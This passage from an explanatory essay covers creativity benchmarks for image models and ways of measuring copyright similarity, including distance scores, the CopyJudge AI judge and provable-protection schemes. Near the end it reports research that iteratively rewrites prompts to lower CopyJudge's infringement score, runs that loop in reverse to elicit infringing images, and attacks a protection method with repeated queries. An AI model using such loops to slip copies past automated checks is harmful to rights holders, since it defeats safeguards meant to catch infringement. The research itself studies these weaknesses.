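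They generated aliens with both limits switched off and asked people to rate the results from 0 to 5, with the ordinary alien counting as 1. Ratings rose to about 4 as the model moved away from the ordinary alien, then fell to 0 when the pictures no longer showed aliens. With the limits on, 70.8 per cent of participants found the aliens more creative than those of an earlier method, ConceptLab, and 75 per cent preferred the vehicles.

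The model often made images improbable in uninteresting ways, such as changing the background of a handbag but not the bag itself, or using vivid colours. Without the second AI model's check, it once turned "fruit" into a human figure with little fruits in the picture, which still satisfied the other limit. When a run produced ugly images, the researchers marked that region of the distribution and steered the model away from it, so people still chose which kinds of improbable images were worth having.

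The probabilities also describe only what the Kandinsky model usually generates, so a vehicle can be very unlikely for the model and still match a concept car from 1935. The method can make a model's output less predictable, and people seem to like the results, but it isn't designed to produce unprecedented pictures and can't identify them.

### An odd request and a new idea

Defenders of image models say the gap is closing, and CF-World gives this some support. On prompts that leave the result out, BAGEL scored 0.16, while BAGEL-CoT, a version that reasons before it draws, scored 0.30, with Qwen as the scorer. Repeat runs varied by only about 0.01, so the gain isn't luck. The bet and Davis's reruns also support the defenders' view. CF-World didn't cover GPT Image 2.6 or Nano Banana 2.1, which Meow Apps' *ai image model comparison* (2026) lists among the newest models this December.

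But better general quality doesn't guarantee success on unprecedented prompts. In repeated runs, Qwen-Image beat FLUX.2 on ordinary scenes but lost to it when the prompt changed a law governing the scene. Lei and colleagues suspect that stronger knowledge of the ordinary world can interfere. Image models have also kept drawing clocks at 10:10 for several generations, while improving at nearly everything else.

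Another reply is that people draw on precedent too. Albrecht Dürer had never seen a rhinoceros when he made his 1515 woodcut of one from a description and a sketch, and he gave it plates like a suit of armour. Alexander thinks people and models do not differ fundamentally here, because what we call understanding is matching deeper patterns. When GPT-4o failed on a harder prompt, with a fox in lipstick holding a basketball and reading a newspaper, he compared the model to a person trying to remember a long instruction after hearing it once.

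The comparison works well for Dürer's rhinoceros but less well for clocks. A person who can tell the time and draws 10:10 when asked for 2:35 will usually notice the mistake. Marcus asked ChatGPT for a tree on top of a monkey and got a tree growing out of the monkey. ChatGPT acknowledged the mistake and then repeated it. Newer systems that can check their own pictures may do better, but in 2025, at least, a system could recognise an error without being able to fix it.

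None of this tests whether a model can have an unprecedented idea, because the horse on the astronaut, the raven with the key and the upward gravity all came from outside the model that drew them. Success shows that a model can make a picture without precedent, contrary to the argument from familiar patterns, but not that it would ever have thought of one. Willison's picture shows a little of what a model adds unprompted. The prompt specified the three riders, the bicycle and some chaos, and the model added a police chase, a falling slice of pizza and a road sign reading "WHY ARE YOU LIKE THIS". The sign is funny, but it's also a familiar kind of internet joke.

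None of the benchmarks described here tests for a new style or genre. CF-World's instructions rule out scenarios that involve only a change of style. Hayes and colleagues asked for blends of existing styles, and the five models they tested succeeded on only 3 to 14 per cent of them. Jiang and colleagues added some style prompts to RareBench, but Stable Diffusion 3.5 scored 91.5 on those without help, so they can't have been far from what it had learned.

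The omission has a practical reason. To score a picture, a benchmark needs a description of the right answer, and whoever writes that description has already done most of the inventing. A researcher could instead train a model only on paintings from before 1860 and check whether it ever produces anything like Impressionism. This test would have a known answer, but it would only show whether the model invents that particular style. If the model produced something different, somebody would have to judge whether it was a new style or a mistake.

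## Could a measurement replace judgement by eye?

The programs that graded counterfactual pictures checked each one against a written description of the right answer. A copyright dispute instead requires comparing two pictures and deciding whether one takes too much of the other's protected expression. If a program could do this reliably, the result wouldn't depend on which jurors heard the case, and a developer could check millions of outputs before anyone sued.

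### Distance to the nearest picture

The simplest score compares two pictures pixel by pixel. A program squares the difference in brightness at each pixel, averages the squares and takes the square root. A distance of 0 means the pictures are identical, and 1 means every pixel has changed from black to white or the reverse. Stable Diffusion's reproduction of a portrait of Ann Graham Lotz was 0.031 from the original.

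Suppose pictures have only six pixels, in three rows of two, where 0 is black and 1 is white. Two photographers who have never met each take a plain picture of a sunset. An illustrator draws a pale heron on the left of a dark page, and an image model copies the heron but puts it on the right.

| Picture | Top row | Middle row | Bottom row |
|---|---|---|---|
| One photographer's sunset | 0.8, 0.8 | 0.6, 0.6 | 0.2, 0.2 |
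| The other photographer's sunset | 0.8, 0.7 | 0.6, 0.6 | 0.2, 0.2 |
| The illustrator's heron | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.9, 0.1 |
| The model's heron | 0.1, 0.9 | 0.1, 0.9 | 0.1, 0.9 |

The sunsets differ at one pixel, so the distance between them is about 0.04, nearly as small as the distance between the Lotz portrait and its copy. But neither photographer copied anything. The two herons are 0.8 apart, even though the model took the illustrator's character.

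More advanced scores compare summaries of the two pictures made by a neural network. One of them, SSCD, uses a network trained to give a picture and its altered versions nearly the same summary, so it is better at matching a heron that has only moved across the page. It may still fail to match a heron that the model has redrawn as a clay figure seen from behind.

Different scores also give different matches. *Mitigating Memorization in Text-to-Image Diffusion via Region-Aware Prompt Augmentation* (2026) compares five of them on the same generated image and candidates. One responds mostly to texture and colour, another to matching corner points, and a third to brightness and contrast. Each of these three produced a different "best" match. SSCD and a similar score gave more plausible matches, but their values for the top candidates were so close that it was hard to say where copying began.

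In *CopyJudge*, Liu, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested how often such scores agree with people. They generated pictures of ten famous cartoon characters and ten artworks with three image models. For each character or artwork, they picked by hand one infringing and one non-infringing picture from each model, which gave 60 pictures of characters and 60 of artworks. Random guessing would be right about half the time.

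| Score | Right on characters | Right on artworks |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel distance | 52% | 50% |
| LPIPS (texture and colour) | 57% | 67% |
| SSCD | 58% | 90% |

These results are best cases, because Liu and colleagues gave each score the threshold that worked best for it. SSCD probably does better on artworks than on characters because a copy of a painting usually keeps its composition, while a character can appear in any pose.

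A very high accuracy figure may only mean the test was easy. *Measuring Similarity between Artistic and AI Generated Images using Siamese Neural Networks* (2026) reports 99.4 per cent accuracy on a test of whether a network scores a matching picture as closer than a mismatched one. A jury has the harder job of deciding whether two pictures that plainly resemble each other are too close.

One principled way to set a similarity threshold is to measure how much the work of independent artists is alike. *Beyond Pairwise Comparisons* finds, for each human artwork, the most similar other human artwork in the same style, then sets the threshold so that only 1 per cent of the human works exceed it.

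But a 1 per cent error rate is high when copies are rare. Suppose a service makes a million pictures, 100 of them are copies, and the program catches all 100. It would also flag about 10,000 innocent pictures, so roughly 99 of every 100 flagged pictures would be innocent. That error rate may be acceptable for a filter, because the service can generate another picture, but it is far too high for deciding who owes damages.

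### What the model finds common

One picture of a sunset can closely resemble another without infringing its copyright, because sunsets look alike and nobody owns the features they share. American courts call such stock elements *scènes à faire* and leave them out when comparing works. *Not All Similarities Are Created Equal* (Hacohen, Haviv and colleagues, 2024) proposes using an image model to identify them. A model tends to produce whatever was common in its training data, so how often it produces a feature could indicate how generic that feature is.

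They showed the tendency by training a small model on 10,000 pictures that each had either two or ten circles. The model sometimes drew other numbers of circles but favoured two and ten. They then erased the dog from a photograph of a dog on a bench and had Stable Diffusion fill the gap. It drew an empty bench. When they erased the apple that covers the man's face in René Magritte's *The Son of Man*, the model mostly drew men's faces, even when the prompt named the painting.

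Under this approach, a face on a man in a hat is generic and an apple in front of it is original. The same test might help the illustrator of the heron. If she erased the cracked monocle and the model always filled in an ordinary bird's eye, that would be evidence that the monocle was her own idea. *Copyright Regenerated* (Hacohen and Elkin-Koren, 2024) develops the legal side of the proposal. Hacohen and colleagues suggest that courts could use such scores to decide how broadly to protect a work, and the Copyright Office could use them to decide what to register.

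The problem is that a feature can be common because many people copied it. If someone erased the spider emblem from a picture of Spider-Man, a model would probably put it back. This measure would therefore rate the costume as generic, but Disney still has rights in it. In a later paper, Haviv and colleagues say that popularity alone doesn't end protection, and that expression loses it by becoming generic or functional. It is hard to tell from a model's habits whether a feature belongs to a famous character or is a convention that anyone may use.

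The test can also mistake conventional work for original work. When Hacohen and colleagues gave the language model GPT-2 the words "play it by", it predicted "yourself" as the next word instead of "ear". A naive score would therefore treat a cliché as fairly original. A score from a model trained mostly on recent photographs might make the same error with a convention of medieval painting.

Hacohen and colleagues call for training data that reflects the culture accurately, without excess duplicates or pirated copies, and for regular updates. They want the scores to help courts decide cases, not settle them. Their experiments illustrate the idea, but they didn't test whether such scores agree with past court decisions.

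### AI judges

A distance score can't explain which features two pictures share. A vision-language model, an AI system that takes in pictures and text together, can at least describe them. Liu and colleagues used one, OpenAI's GPT-4o, to imitate a test that the Second Circuit set out for software in 1992, in *Computer Associates v. Altai*. It has three steps:

1. *Abstraction.* The model describes each picture's composition, colours, themes and other elements.
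2. *Filtration.* A second copy of the model removes whatever it thinks nobody can own, such as common motifs.
3. *Comparison.* Three more copies each give a score from 0 to 1, a confidence level and a reason. They read one another's answers and can revise their own, for up to five rounds. A final copy then combines the answers into one score.

The researchers also showed the models some pairs of pictures that people had already rated. This system, CopyJudge, was right on 55 of 60 pictures of cartoon characters, far better than the distance scores, and on 56 of 60 artworks.

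CopyJudge did less well on 4,000 pairs from a collection that people had rated for similarity from 0 to 5. Liu and colleagues counted a rating of 4 or more as infringement, and CopyJudge was right 76 per cent of the time. But only about 27 per cent of the pairs were rated that high, so a program that never found infringement would have been right about 73 per cent of the time. The published figures imply that CopyJudge flagged slightly under half of the highly rated pairs, and that about 45 per cent of the pairs it flagged had lower ratings. A rival score trained on 36,000 pairs from the same collection was right 80 per cent of the time on the 4,000 pairs, but only 62 per cent on the cartoon characters.

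Neither set of answers came from a court. One consists of people's judgements of how alike two pictures are, including likeness in things that nobody owns, and the other consists of the researchers' own opinions. CopyJudge's accuracy therefore measures how well it agrees with people who judged by eye. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they had too little human-labelled data to assess this fully.

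*Can Large Vision-Language Models Detect Images Copyright Infringement from GenAI?* (2025) tested six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, and found that they often flagged innocent pictures that the researchers had designed to be tricky. The models focused on particular features and missed the picture as a whole. A feature-based test might match a generated picture of a stout plumber in a red cap to Super Mario even if nobody would confuse the two. Much better models are available now, so these error rates are probably out of date.

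Better models wouldn't stop people from working around the judge. Liu and colleagues took prompts that led Stable Diffusion to reproduce 200 memorised pictures and had another AI model rewrite them, guided by CopyJudge's criticisms. After ten rounds, the average infringement score had fallen from 0.87 to 0.47. A developer could use this loop to avoid copying, but a user who wants to keep the heron could run it too. The score might fall because the picture had changed or because the loop had found something CopyJudge overlooks, and we couldn't tell which from the score alone. The researchers also ran the loop in reverse, to find prompts that named no protected work but still produced infringing pictures.

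### A limit on the odds of copying

Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, take a different approach and limit how likely a model is to copy in the first place. They compare the real model with a "safe" one that never had access to a particular work. The real model is *k-near access-free* if, for every prompt, every copyrighted work in its training data and every possible output,

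probability under the real model ≤ 2ᵏ × probability under the safe model

If k is 0, the two models behave identically, and each increase of 1 doubles the permitted difference. The same limit applies to the combined probability of all outputs that are substantially similar to the work.

Suppose a model that never learned from the lighthouse photograph has a 2⁻³⁰ chance (about one in a billion) of producing something substantially similar to it. If k is 10, the real model's chance is at most 2¹⁰ × 2⁻³⁰ = 2⁻²⁰, about one in a million. If k is 30, the limit is 1, so there is no guarantee.

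The definition allows for accidental likeness, as copyright does. Even the safe model could produce a similar lighthouse by chance, and the real model meets the definition as long as it is not much more likely to do so.

To build such a model, a developer can divide the training data into two halves with no copyrighted work in both, and train a model on each. For every possible output, the developer takes the smaller of the two models' probabilities, then scales the results so that they add up to 1. In this example, model A learned from the lighthouse photograph and returns it half the time, and model B learned from a page of the heron book and returns that half the time:

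| Output | Model A | Model B | Smaller of the two | After scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lighthouse photograph | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| The page with the heron | 0% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| All other pictures | 50% | 50% | 50% | 100% |

Both copies disappear, and the other pictures become twice as likely as under either model, so k is 1. Because these probabilities are hard to calculate for a large image model, Vyas and colleagues also describe a version that samples pictures from an ordinary model and rejects any that are much more likely under that model than under the models trained on halves of the data.

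The method works only if the developer can keep all versions of a work on one side of the split. If reposted copies of the lighthouse photograph end up in both halves, both models may reproduce it, and taking the smaller probability won't remove it. By dividing the data into more parts, Vyas and colleagues extend the method to works that appear a limited number of times, but the developer still has to find the copies.

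### Is copyright a kind of privacy?

Near access-freeness resembles differential privacy, a standard for protecting personal data that an algorithm meets if adding or removing one person's record barely changes its output. The legal scholar Niva Elkin-Koren and three colleagues argue that copyright can't be reduced to privacy, because rules like these are both too strict and too lenient. They are too strict because they limit a model's use of things the law leaves open, such as ideas, works in the public domain and anything covered by fair use. They are too lenient because a work's expression, such as the look of Spider-Man, may appear in many other training pictures, so the model can reproduce it without depending much on any one of them.

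Vyas and colleagues had already distinguished protecting privacy from protecting copyright. A system that reveals someone's diagnosis breaches their privacy whatever the wording, while copyright protects only the wording. Their rule also limits only a model's outputs, so a model could store all its training data and still comply if it never produced anything too similar.

Cohen (2025), in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, accepts both of Elkin-Koren and colleagues' criticisms but calls the idea of reducing copyright to privacy a straw man. Cohen, a computer scientist, wants a condition that is enough to prevent infringement, so it may be too strict and also prevent some lawful outputs. If it were too lenient, a model could satisfy it and still infringe.

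Cohen shows that near access-freeness is too lenient in this sense. Suppose a user types a prompt that gives only the ideas in the heron book, "a heron in a cracked monocle and a patched yellow raincoat". Model A, which learned from the book, always returns the same page from it. Model B, which did not learn from the book, has a 2⁻³⁰ chance of producing that page. The smaller of the two models' probabilities is 2⁻³⁰ for the page and zero for everything else, so after scaling, the combined model returns the page every time. For this prompt k is 30, so the limit on the page's probability is 1. The guarantee therefore holds even though the user gets an exact copy without asking for one.

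A developer could insist on a small k for every prompt, but Cohen proves that this isn't enough either, because each answer can reveal a little about the training data and a user can ask many times. These proofs use models built to fail, and Cohen accepts that the method may still help in many natural settings. Cohen also describes an experiment in which Li, Shen and Kawaguchi attacked one version of the method. Repeated requests raised the chance of a copy from 0.4 to 13.6 per cent with the picture's original caption, and from 8.5 to 77.4 per cent with specially written prompts. Their implementation differed from the original, so Cohen treats this as strong evidence of a weakness, not proof.

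There is also a legal objection, much like the one to Dai and Gifford's test. Katherine Lee, A. Feder Cooper and James Grimmelmann argue that a copier cannot use as a defence the claim that they would have copied the work from somewhere else. Cohen agrees, and thinks that any protection near access-freeness offers comes from making similar outputs rare.

Cohen's alternative takes its name from software engineering, where a "clean room" team writes a compatible program from a description of the original without looking at its code. Cohen calls a user blameless if they would very rarely produce something similar to a given work when using a model trained without that work or anything derived from it. The developer must guarantee that a blameless user will also rarely copy with the real model.

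Cohen proves that a developer can offer this guarantee by training with differential privacy on a "golden" collection, in which each copyrighted work's expression appears in at most one item. For example, the collection could include the cover of *Abbey Road* or one parody of it, but not both.

The guarantee is weak for large collections. In the simplest version of Cohen's formula, the user's chance of copying in the clean room is multiplied by the number of copyrighted works and by e^ε, where a larger ε means weaker privacy. With 200,000 works and ε set to 5, the multiplier is about 30 million. A user with a one-in-a-billion chance in the clean room has at most a 3 per cent chance in practice, and a user with a one-in-a-million chance gets no guarantee. Cohen guesses that careful users fall between those two, but admits having no good argument that people can avoid being influenced by works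 they know. The method is most practical for collections of tens of thousands of items, and Cohen thinks it "hopeless" to build a golden collection large enough to train a general model from scratch.

Even with a perfect guarantee of this kind, somebody would still have to look at a picture to judge whether it is too similar to an earlier one. Vyas and colleagues limit the chance of a "substantially similar" output without defining the term, and Cohen deliberately treats it as a black box, leaving a decision that a judge or jury might make.

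### Scores as evidence

A measurement can still help find the pictures people should look at. Once Midjourney hands over its training data, the studios' experts can't inspect every picture, but a program could rank the pictures by likeness to a disputed output, and the experts could examine the top hundred. Researchers found copies in Stable Diffusion in much the same way.

In the Ninth Circuit, an expert could present such a ranking, or a score for how common a feature is, in the extrinsic part of the comparison. In the intrinsic part, jurors could still decide that a highly ranked picture has a different feel. A score may persuade them more than it should, because "0.91 similar" sounds more exact than "quite similar". The other side would need to ask what the program compared, who chose the threshold and how often it flags works made independently.

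One threshold can't suit every work, because a conventional product photograph gets much thinner protection than a character. Haviv and colleagues want researchers who report copying to say whether the likeness is literal, whether it persists across varied prompts, whether similar pictures would arise without access to the original, and what the person extracting a picture already knew. These details would be more useful to a judge than a single number.

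Cohen proposes another use for a simple count, which is to make a developer pay for a user's infringement if the copied work appeared too often in the training data. Experts could examine the data and testify about how many times the work appears, without reconstructing what the user intended. They would still have to decide which items count as versions of the same work, but that may be easier than deciding who is to blame.

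### One file, two purposes

None of these measurements accounts for the purpose of a use, which is what transformative use has mostly depended on since the Warhol decision. If a critic prints the generated heron beside an essay mocking the illustrator's book, and a shop prints the same file on birthday cards, any program that compares pictures will give both uses the same score, though only the critic has a good case for fair use. Judged only by distance from the original, a search engine's thumbnail would also look less transformative than Warhol's orange Prince, but the courts ruled the opposite.

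Vyas and colleagues leave fair use out of their definition because it depends too much on the particular application. CopyJudge's AI judges receive pictures and instructions, but no information about who is using the generated picture or why. A developer could give an AI judge more context, such as the critic's essay, the price of the cards and the illustrator's licensing record. The judge would then have to decide how broadly to describe each purpose. Kagan and Sotomayor disagreed about this after reading the same record.
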